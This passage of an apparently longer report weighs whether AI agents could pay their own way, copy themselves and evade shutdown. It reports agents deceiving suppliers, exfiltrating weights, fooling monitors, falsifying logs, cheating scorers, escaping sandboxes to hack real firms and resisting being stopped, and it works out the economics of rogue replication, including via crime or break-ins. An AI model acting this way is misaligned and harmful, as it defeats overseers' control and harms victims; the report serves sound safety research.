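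An agent running an open-weight model on one data-centre graphics chip (GPU), rented at $1.50 an hour, would spend $36 a day on the chip. Qu and colleagues cite a report by Benavides of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly $29 a day. With that income, the first agent would lose about $7 a day before paying for anything else. It would break even on the chip at a rent of about $1.19 an hour. At $1 an hour, the price Qu and colleagues mention for one inexpensive system, it would have about $5 a day left for tools, storage, fees and mistakes.

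The $200 is weak evidence because it is one person's account of a single week and doesn't include costs. A platform made the payments, so the agent needed an account that the platform would pay. The income was also less than ten cents a post. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models available in November 2026, costs $40 per million tokens of output, according to thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word, so ten cents buys 2,500 tokens, or a post of under 2,000 words with no money left for planning it. A cheaper model could write the posts for much less, but the income might not last, because a platform has little reason to keep paying for thousands of machine-written posts.

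Transaction fees matter mainly to agents that sell very cheap things. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, notes that card processors charge a minimum of about $0.30 plus a percentage, while some blockchain networks charge fractions of a cent. A card fee would exceed the price of a ten-cent sale but take only a small share of a $200 job. Few customers use cryptocurrency, though, so an agent that accepts nothing else loses most of its possible customers. Allen and colleagues write that cryptocurrency "lacks significant traction in the payments sector", and that its supporters still have to show with numbers that it serves agents better than ordinary payment systems do.

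Failed attempts can be the biggest cost of all. If an attempt at a job costs *c*, the client pays *P* only for acceptable work, and the agent succeeds with probability *s*, then the agent makes money on average when

$$s > \frac{c}{P}$$

An agent that spends $50 on each attempt at a $200 job therefore needs to succeed more than a quarter of the time.

### Freelance work

The best evidence on *s* comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers on the site Upwork had already completed, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements, sound effects and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects had a median price of $200 and an average price of $632.60, and took a person a median of 11.5 hours. Each agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did. Three experts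 then decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in the ranking of 10 November 2026, almost twice the 21.3% of second-placed Claude Opus 5.5. The Center for AI Safety, which created the test with Scale AI, says the top score is doubling every three months. That can't go on for long, since two more doublings would take it past 100%.

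These scores do not show whether the work would cover its costs. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the spending limit per project as $50 by default and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Dividing the limit by the success rate gives the maximum average cost per accepted project. This is $600 for Claude Opus 4.8, which succeeded 8.3% of the time, and about $950 for Fable 5, although Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects. Actual spending was lower where agents finished under the limit, but these maximums show that a better model is not necessarily closer to covering its costs.

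Whether Fable 5.2 can earn its running costs depends on which costs and prices one uses. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) gives an average cost of $26.54 per task on a different set of tests, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The table shows the success rate an agent needs to break even at that cost and at the two spending limits.

| Cost of one attempt | Success rate needed at the median price ($200) | Success rate needed at the average price ($632.60) |
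|---|---|---|
| $26.54 | 13% | 4% |
| $50 | 25% | 8% |
| $150 | 75% | 24% |

A success rate of 41.3% is enough to cover costs in every case in the table except a $150 attempt at a $200 job. The October 2025 rate of 2.5% was too low in every case. The average price probably overstates what agents can earn, because a few expensive projects raise it and agents do best on other kinds of work. Scale Labs lists sound effects, logos, report writing and data retrieval among the early successes, and Welingelichte Kringen reports that building plans and 3D models of houses remain among the hardest jobs.

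The best reason to think that freelance work could already pay is that a self-supporting agent could choose its jobs, so a low average score would not matter if the agent were reliable at something people buy. But it would have to know which jobs it can do. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as the time a person needed for a project rose, so an agent could not simply pick the short ones. It also could not rely on its own opinion of the result. When the Center built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, although its actual 3D model was malformed. With no person checking its work, an agent might send clients many such results and soon lose its reputation.

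The index also starts after a freelancer has won the job and leaves out projects that require direct contact with the client, so an agent never has to find customers, compete on price, answer complaints or chase payment. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole digital job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

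Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work support the same conclusion. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, which required them to gather context and use several tools. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the scoring criteria on average. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Work that meets about two-thirds of the criteria can be very useful to a colleague who fixes the rest, but a client may pay nothing for it if it comes from an agent working alone.

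Another reason to discount the 41.3% is that the top five models in the November ranking are all private, so their developers could cut the agent off. An agent that avoided this by running an open-weight model would probably do worse. But if the best open-weight models are less than a year behind, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, an agent could be running a model as good as Fable 5.2 on rented chips by the end of 2027.

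### Running a shop

Running a shop tests some skills that freelance projects don't, such as setting prices, reordering stock and dealing with customers who want something for nothing. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, built a simulated vending-machine business in which an agent starts with $500 and tries to end a simulated year with as much money as possible. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of its success came from dishonesty. Andon Labs reported that the model, which had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, fixed prices with competitors, misled suppliers and promised a refund that it then decided not to pay.

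Real customers have been harder to handle. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, while people restocked it. The shop lost money as the model sold metal cubes below cost and staff talked it into discounts. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that newer models with better tools had largely stopped making weekly losses, though people still had to step in. That month the *Wall Street Journal* tried a version in its newsroom, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red after journalists persuaded it to give stock away.

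The two sets of results suggest that the skills of ordinary business are within reach, but that agents are vulnerable to people who set out to exploit them. This vulnerability is likely to matter more for an agent with no owner. A shopkeeper who makes a bad deal can call the manager, and Anthropic could add money to the till. An agent with no owner has nobody to replace the reserve it gives away, and more people would try to exploit it once they heard that it could be talked into things.

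A small shop is also a poor guide to how much an agent would need to earn. A profit of $7,500 a year is about $21 a day, while the GPU in the example above costs $36 a day.

### Money from enthusiasts

Some agents, such as those on Spore.fun, already raise money by selling tokens instead of work. The buyers are people who hope the tokens will rise in price or who like the idea of an AI that has to support itself. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a study of Spore.fun found that agents exploited quirks in the platform's rules and that their descendants' behavior diverged.

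This is better evidence than the simulated shop in one respect, because the buyers and the money were real. But a token sale is closer to a donation than to a wage. An agent that raises $5,000 can rent the $36-a-day GPU for about 139 days, and then it has to find new buyers or convince the old ones to pay again.

### Servers that pay their own rent

In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) study what happens to an agent that can spend money and copy itself but has no steady income. They built software that lets a server share video files, hold Bitcoin, renew its own lease and pay for further servers that do the same. Fixed rules, not an AI model, make the decisions. They ran the real software against a private copy of the Bitcoin network and an imitation of an online server marketplace, all on one workstation, with each simulated day lasting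 about 22 seconds.

One run began with a single server that had €10,000 and no income. It and its descendants had grown to 33 servers by day 25, and no more appeared after that. The first server expired on day 49 and the last on day 153. Rent was €98 per server for 30 days, so €10,000 could have kept one server running for 3,061 days, more than eight years. Copying split that time among 33 servers, which lasted about 93 days each on average. A population can appear to thrive while it spends a fixed sum faster, so the number of copies in the first month is weak evidence of whether they can last.

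In the other run, the researchers supplied income from outside. The population stayed between about 40 and 80 servers for most of 510 simulated days, during which 268 servers started and 190 expired. This shows that servers can keep copying themselves and paying rent for a long time if they have enough money, but Dogariu and Pouwelse are clear that it doesn't show they would have enough. They set the income at ten times the rent, partly because their test network lost about half of all payments. Even after those losses, the servers received roughly five times what they needed.

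Each server also inherited a level of caution from its parent, with small random changes. More cautious servers kept larger reserves before they copied themselves. The less cautious half made copies about 50% faster while money was coming in, and they did not die more often when it stopped. The pauses in income were short, so this result might reverse in a long slump. Between day 90 and day 450, the share of servers with middling caution fell from 43% to 16%, while the least and most cautious groups both grew, and the population as a whole did not become steadily less cautious.

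The researchers calculate that storage on these servers costs €241 per terabyte per month, roughly ten times the price of ordinary commercial storage. The only customers with a reason to pay that much would be people whose files other companies refuse to host or might be forced to delete. The experiment used only freely licensed videos, but a business that depended on such customers would attract people who want to store illegal material.

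The servers were less independent than their self-copying suggests. They checked for new versions of their software every minute and installed them automatically, so whoever controlled the code could change every server at once, although the researchers plan to replace this with a vote. All of the servers also rented from a single marketplace. Sharing files is also cheap. Each server cost €3.27 a day, about a tenth as much as the rented GPU, so a system that had to run a capable AI model would need about ten times the income to cover its costs.

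### How much money copying takes

An agent that exactly breaks even can persist, but it can't afford to copy itself. Suppose each copy earns *r* a day and costs *c* a day to run, and that starting a new copy takes a sum *F*, which covers setting it up and giving it some money to live on. If the agent spends its whole surplus on copying, the number of new copies per existing copy per day is

$$a = \frac{r-c}{F}$$

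This is the copying rate *a* from the race between copying and takedown. If each new copy gets 30 days' rent, as the experimental servers did, on a GPU that rents for $36 a day, *F* is $1,080. To reach the copying rate of 0.10 used earlier, each copy would need to earn $144 a day, four times its running cost, leaving a surplus of $108. Just to keep pace with a takedown rate of 0.08, it would need to earn about $122 a day, whereas the blog-writing agent earned $29.

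If an agent gave each copy only three days' rent, *F* would fall to $108, and an income of about $47 a day would give the same copying rate of 0.10. But such copies would have to earn almost at once, and a few days of low income could end a whole generation. Takedown also costs the agents money if people seize a copy's wallet as well as its server. A population therefore needs more than break-even income to spread, and the income it needs rises with the takedown rate, so people can make copying unaffordable without finding every copy.

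### Three sources of income, and how many copies each could support

**Useful work** is the most dependable source of income, because customers come back. The number of copies it can support is limited by what customers will spend, and competition makes that limit lower than it looks. Better models are available to everyone. If an AI can produce an acceptable logo for about $64 (at $26.54 an attempt and a 41.3% success rate), a law-abiding firm can use the same AI and sell logos for not much more. The $200 price in the Remote Labor Index reflects human labour, and it would fall once many sellers stopped using any. A rogue agent would have to compete at the lower price while paying for things its rivals avoid, such as moving between hosts, replacing banned accounts and finding customers who will deal with an anonymous seller. However, it would pay no taxes, salaries or legal fees. Whether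 those savings outweigh the extra costs probably varies by type of work, and the likely result is a modest population of rogue agents doing the types of work where they do.

**Speculation** could support a few agents for a while. If enthusiasts put $1 million a year into tokens that pay for agents' computing, that would keep 76 copies running, each on a $36-a-day GPU. More copies would not bring in more money, since they would all appeal to the same enthusiasts, and the copies would tend to fail together when interest faded. A smaller income from many unrelated customers would be more reliable.

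**Crime** makes the arithmetic worrying. The fraudster in the earlier examples took $10,000 a day, which would pay for 277 copies at $36 each even if the other 276 earned nothing. At that margin, an agent could copy itself as fast as it could find machines, without being limited by money. However, banks and exchanges can freeze funds, and victims' complaints increase the takedown rate. None of the experiments above measures the net effect, and researchers could hardly test it ethically on real victims. The vending simulation at least suggests that the boundary between work and crime is not firm for a model told to maximise profit.

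An agent could also avoid most of its costs by breaking into other people's computers and running there. It would pay no rent, so the largest terms on the right of the break-even condition would fall close to zero, and it could keep going with almost no income. Its survival would then depend on whether it could get into new machines faster than their owners removed it, rather than on the GPU prices and success rates discussed in this section.

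## Whether AI systems can copy themselves and keep running

An agent that can pay for a server, or break into one, still has to install a working copy of itself there. The copy then has to keep running while hosting companies, victims and investigators try to remove it. Researchers know much more about whether agents can copy themselves than about whether the copies would survive, because they can test copying in a laboratory within hours, while survival depends on how people respond over weeks or months.

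### Tests of the separate skills

The most detailed set of tests is UK AISI's *RepliBench* (2025). UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. Its researchers listed what an AI system would have to do to copy itself across the internet, then divided each item until the pieces were small enough to test. They arrived at 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four stages:

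- obtaining a model's weights;
- obtaining money or compute;
- setting up a working copy on new machines;
- keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control.

The tests ran in a closed environment, with imitations of services such as payment firms and cloud companies. The best of seven models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when the researchers used the hardest version of each. The scoring is generous, because a model passes a task if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of passing is above one half when

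$$1-(1-s)^{10} > \frac{1}{2}$$

which requires *s* to be only about 6.7%. A model could fail a task 13 times out of 14 and still score above 50% on it.

The models did well on tasks with clear interfaces, such as using a cloud company's website or sending cryptocurrency, and they persuaded some simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at the identity check, and they struggled to set up lasting copies or to get model weights past realistic security. Some low scores may reflect reluctance rather than inability, because in some runs a model noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, or skipped steps that looked unethical.

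UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 task families over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. The 60% figure is an average over all attempts, a stricter measure than requiring one success in ten attempts. Models were best at obtaining money and compute and worst at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. UK AISI considered them unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

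### Why passing the parts does not show the whole

UK AISI designed RepliBench so that a model that cannot do its tasks probably cannot replicate itself. But even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could, as UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out.

If an agent completes each of the four stages 60% of the time, its chance of completing all four in a row is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. If it can try each stage up to three times, it gets through each one 94% of the time and through all four 77% of the time. Its chance of success therefore depends heavily on the consequences of a failed attempt. In a test the agent starts again, but in the real world a failure might lead a cloud company to close the agent's account or alert an investigator.

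Mistakes also carry over from one stage to the next. Each task in a test begins from a correct set-up, but in a real attempt, each stage begins from whatever the agent did before. A copy with a small fault might answer its first requests and then fail a week later, when its lease needs renewing.

An agent that fails some of the tasks may still be able to replicate by a route that avoids them. An agent that runs an open-weight model does not need to steal weights, and one that breaks into computers does not need to open a cloud account or pass an identity check. UK AISI therefore limits its claim to its own model of how replication would happen.

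### A complete copy in a laboratory

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research reported tests of the whole sequence. They told an agent to break into another machine and install a working AI model there, along with the software and instructions that would make it an agent too. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model doing the work | Success rate when the agent did not refuse | Success rate over all runs | Model it copied |
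|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% | Qwen3.5-122B |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% | Qwen3.5-122B |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% | Qwen3.5-122B |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% | Qwen3.5-122B |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% | Qwen3.5-122B |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% | Itself |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight, smaller) | 33% | 27% | Itself |

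The rates for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 each come from 36 attempts. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between about 2% and 18% for Opus 4 and between about 65% and 90% for Opus 4.6, so luck is very unlikely to explain the improvement.

The Claude models copied Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead of themselves. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so the researchers supplied Qwen's. Each copy is only as capable as the model it runs. An agent running on Opus 4.6 might make the first copy with an 81% chance of success per attempt, but that copy and any later ones would run on Qwen and succeed 19% of the time.

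Air and colleagues also made the task easy. Each target had a single, simple security flaw and none of the defences that companies normally add. The researchers told the agent where the target was and made sure its chips could run the model. They think finding such machines on the internet is probably the main obstacle to replication outside a laboratory, but they did not test whether an agent could find them.

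In one run, the smaller Qwen model received a single instruction on one machine and then copied itself to three more in turn. The four machines were on three continents, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it. Chains were usually less reliable. In a separate series using the larger Qwen model, 9% of attempts succeeded at the second step and 6% at the third.

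At one attempt an hour and a 33% success rate, each copy would make about eight new copies a day, 80 times the copying rate of 0.10 in the earlier examples. That would not happen outside the laboratory, because copies would not each be given a fresh, undefended machine. But the figure suggests that a shortage of such machines, rather than a lack of copying skill, would limit the population's growth.

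The study also updates UK AISI's finding that models were poor at setting up copies. Qwen3.5-122B gained control of the target in 64% of its attempts but produced a working copy in only 19%, so installing the model was harder for it than breaking in. Claude Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 attempts and produced a working copy in 29. On this evidence, the best models had largely overcome this weakness by early 2026, at least on machines without defences.

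The study provides no evidence about lasting, because nobody tried to remove the copies.

### What outside specialists made of it

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026) quotes specialists who were less alarmed than the researchers. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, described an AI agent carrying out fairly standard break-in steps in order. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, called the system "a worm with a planner attached" (a worm is malware that spreads by itself), but he thought the speed of improvement was new.

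Watkins is cautious mainly because a large model's files take up hundreds of gigabytes, and moving them across a company's network would produce traffic that its security staff could notice. He thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos cannot feasibly copy itself at present because it needs too much hardware.

Air and colleagues reply that moving large models and starting new AI servers are routine in organisations that own suitable machines. They add that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. Watkins is persuasive about the largest models, but his argument is weaker for the smaller Qwen model, which runs on one data-centre chip and succeeded as often as GPT-5.4 when neither refused. Model size limits which models could spread, but this will protect people less as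 small models improve.

Watkins also expects trouble from criminals who use AI agents to speed up ordinary attacks, well before any model escapes by itself. That order of events seems more likely, but a criminal who releases a self-copying agent may not keep a way to switch it off. People trying to remove the copies would then face the same problem as if the agent had escaped.

### Ability and inclination

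The tests so far measure whether an agent can copy itself when told to. Whether it would do so without instructions is a separate question, which researchers call propensity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines this as how often, and why, AI systems use abilities that undermine control.

UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. How reassuring this is depends on how many runs it observed. If the true rate of attempts per run is *q*, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1−*q*)ⁿ. After 10,000 runs without an attempt, a researcher could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 3 in 10,000. If companies started a million similar runs a day, there could still be up to about 300 attempts a day. Testing therefore cannot easily show that an inclination is too rare to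 matter when so many agents are running.

AI models have tried to copy themselves when researchers put them under pressure. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues further trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. This shows that a model can have a reason to escape and act on it, but the researchers had to create the situation that gave it that reason.

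Ordinary work can also give an agent a reason to copy itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the Shanghai AI Laboratory in which each agent had to keep a service available to users. The service was the agent itself, running as several instances on a group of computers, and an automatic process kept shutting instances down to save resources. The instructions did not mention copying.

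Of the 21 model versions in the test, 14 started new copies in at least 60% of their runs. But only seven ever set up what the situation required, an independent copy that the automatic process would not shut down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 70% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. Many other models kept adding copies where the process would remove them, and some created far more than the service needed.

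This is weak evidence that AI systems want to survive. The agents had instructions to take "appropriate measures" if the number of instances fell, and a human engineer might also have added instances. The agents already had permission to start programs on those computers, and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. But the experiment shows that agents may copy themselves without being told to if it helps them do their job.

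The laboratory's earlier experiments also suggest that more capable models are not always more inclined to copy themselves. Some highly capable models respected every limit on copying, while others of similar ability made far more copies than they needed. In some cases, models resumed copying when threatened with shutdown, even though the researchers had prohibited it. So developers can probably train models to copy themselves less, but a prohibition in the instructions is not enough by itself.

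METR's *Progress Report March – June* (2026) describes agents at AI companies that routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks to finish them or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which researchers linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

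If agents overreach mainly to complete their tasks, they would be most likely to copy themselves when copying helped with the task. Air and colleagues expect such copying to become more common, because developers are training models to pursue goals over longer periods, and an agent with a long task does better if nobody shuts it down. This prediction comes from theory, but developers could test it by running the Shanghai experiment on each new model.

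### Unauthorised agents inside AI companies

An agent that works inside an AI company needs fewer of the skills in RepliBench, since the company's weights and compute are already close at hand. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It examined whether agents at these companies could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

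METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected such deployments to become considerably more robust in the coming months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

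A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The best models at the time had to work through hard problems in written steps that monitors can read, so METR thought they would find it very hard to evade the monitors in the same way. That protection would disappear if future models could plan an escape without writing anything down.

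The companies had some influence over what METR published. Each could withdraw without outsiders knowing and could remove non-public information about itself. METR also acknowledges sometimes leaving out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. But the companies had no right to approve the final text, and METR stands by its findings. The arrangement is more a reason to be careful about companies outside the four, whose security may be worse, than a reason to doubt the overall judgement.

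### How long a system can keep going

It is much easier for an AI system to escape for an hour than to stay free for a year. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that a loss of control would require AI systems to combine several abilities in sequence, over long periods and in the real world, and that this was "beyond current systems". Models had shown these abilities only in rudimentary forms, and their attempts typically failed in basic ways or were detected. One result behind this judgement came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which by then were well behind the best models.

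Models have since become able to complete much longer tasks. Researchers usually express a task's length as the time a skilled person would need. UK AISI's tests include software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. The best models succeeded at these less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by mid-2025. METR found that in February and March 2026, agents inside AI companies were completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. For example, they could recreate a complex program without seeing its code.

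UK AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI systems could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, it would grow 2.8-fold in a year. Air and colleagues cite a 2026 METR estimate of roughly four months for tasks in general, which would mean eightfold growth in a year.

So anyone who relied on the February judgement because models could not sustain long pieces of work would have to reconsider. Since then, Air and colleagues have also shown a model carrying out the whole copying sequence unaided, and agents under test have reached real systems outside their test environments. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists these incidents.

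But the new measurements are weaker evidence that agents could keep themselves running than they seem. An agent writing software can run the program and see at once whether it works. An agent hiding on a rented server gets no such feedback when the hosting company starts to suspect it, and may learn of its mistake only when the server is shut off. METR found that agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating opponents, which are skills they would need to avoid being shut down. It also found that the agent had cheated in some of the apparently successful runs on long tasks.

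Task length also differs from time spent running. An agent might finish a week's worth of human work in an afternoon, while a copy that stayed online for a month might have only a few hours of work to do. How long a copy lasts depends on how rarely it makes a fatal mistake. If it had a 1-in-50 chance of making one each day, it would last 50 days on average. Halving that chance would double its average life with no change in task length.

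Reviews of the evidence are more cautious than the latest results. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to a loss of control. They rated autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they had of it pointed in opposite directions. Pan and colleagues reported that models could copy themselves, though Air and colleagues say that study gave the agent direct access to the target machine. RepliBench's results suggested that models still lacked some of the skills. Both findings could be right, since copying a model to an open machine is much easier than everything else on UK AISI's list.

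By "speculative", Uuk and colleagues mean that the evidence is limited, not that replication is improbable. Their paper was published in October 2026, but their search for studies ended in August 2025, so the rating does not account for the Palisade results. Those results would strengthen the case that models can copy themselves, but would do little to close what Uuk and colleagues call a substantial gap between doing the component tasks and replicating under realistic conditions.

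Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to produce realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities. To find out whether a self-copying agent could survive on the internet for a year, someone would have to release one and see whether anybody could get rid of it.

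## Whether people could still shut it down

In 2026, AI agents being tested broke into other organisations' computers several times, and accounts of these incidents show how long people took to notice the agents and stop them.

### Intrusions in 2026

| Whose agents, and whose systems | First intrusion | Who noticed, and when | Where the agents ran | What stopped them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, in the week of 13 July; OpenAI, on 19 and 20 July | OpenAI's research environment | Many runs ended on 12 July; Hugging Face contained the intrusion; OpenAI shut down the main model by 23 July |
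| Anthropic's, at three organisations | April | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | An outside partner's test environment | Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July |
| An independent researcher's, at WorkOS | 25 October | WorkOS, on 30 October | The researcher's test environment | WorkOS closed public access to the tool that the agent had entered |

The Hugging Face case is the best documented. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents were meant to have no direct internet access, but they found a way out and searched for anything that might help them pass the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Cotra and two other researchers carried out at OpenAI's offices, estimates that about 700 agents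 joined the attack.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its data, unaware that its own agents were responsible. It made the connection on 20 July, after the agents' attack on OpenAI's systems set off an alert about odd activity in its network. OpenAI would probably have found out anyway, because Hugging Face's investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server.

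### Slow to recognise, quick to stop

OpenAI took ten weeks to find out what had happened, then three days to shut down the model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents on a shared system that it was supposed to use only for fetching software. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through that system, and one of OpenAI's teams saw some of this at the time. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the shared system, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

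OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July alarm did not know about the agents' messages to each other or understand what they meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly calls the episode a failure to act on warnings. Both descriptions fit. People at OpenAI noticed something wrong at least three times before the attack on Hugging Face, and each time the tests continued or restarted within days. The people who had seen the warnings and the people who could stop the tests did not have the same information, so better alarms would not have fixed this.

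It is also unclear how much human action contributed to the attack's end. METR found that many of the agents stopped early on 12 July, when a large share of two separate batches cut off at the same moment, and it does not know why. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so the cut-off was very unlikely to have been a response to it. If those runs had lasted another week, Hugging Face would have faced many more active agents while trying to remove them.

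The shutdown missed another version of the same model that was still in light use, which OpenAI found and stopped on 29 July. Responders also had to delete 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and rebuild the cluster of machines the agents had taken over. Thorough cleanup mattered because on 19 July agents in a separate test, running on a different model, had regained administrator access using material that the July agents had left behind. What an agent leaves behind adds to *R* in the harm formula unless someone cleans it up.

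Anthropic found its own incidents only by going back through old records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recommends that other developers do the same. The earliest intrusion dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, so it went unrecognised for about three months. The review covered more than 141,000 test runs, as Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic began it on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, and had found all three incidents by the following day, so it could have done the same search at any time since April.

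*Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three victim organisations had not noticed the intrusion. Suppose that each victim has a one-in-three chance of noticing. Then the chance that three victims all miss an intrusion is about 30%, and the chance that ten all miss it is under 2%. Three organisations are far too few to establish the real rate, but the arithmetic suggests that an agent that breaks into many places will be noticed, while one that stays in two or three might remain there for a long time.

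Old records may also become less reliable. METR found that OpenAI's agents had researched ways to alter the record of their actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. The agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, but a falsified record would also mislead a human investigator.

### Cases from the autumn

The WorkOS case began outside any AI company. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) reports that a security researcher was testing ARTEX, an AI tool for finding weaknesses in computer systems, when the agent left its test environment and got into an internal sales tool at WorkOS, which makes software for developers. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system on 30 October, but the agent had already finished its bulk download of customer records,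 according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026).

WorkOS shut the agent out within hours of noticing it, but did not announce that an AI agent was responsible until 6 November, after the researcher had come forward. Investigators confirmed that the researcher's tool was responsible, but the claim that the agent escaped by accident comes from the researcher. Other people have deliberately used ARTEX in attacks, including some on South Korean banks, and a victim would find it hard to tell from the damage whether an agent had escaped or a criminal was using it.

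In another October case the agents were harder to keep out. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of a BleepingComputer report, describes about 40 agents that the research company Trajectory Labs had told never to give up on an impossible task. On 20 October they began probing the website of Epoch AI for confidential material. Epoch AI noticed while the agents were still active and set up a channel for them to message its staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found their way back to the real one, and when their direct access ended they tried other routes. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The account is second-hand, but it fits the Shanghai laboratory's finding that agents may resist being stopped simply because stopping gets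 in the way of the job.

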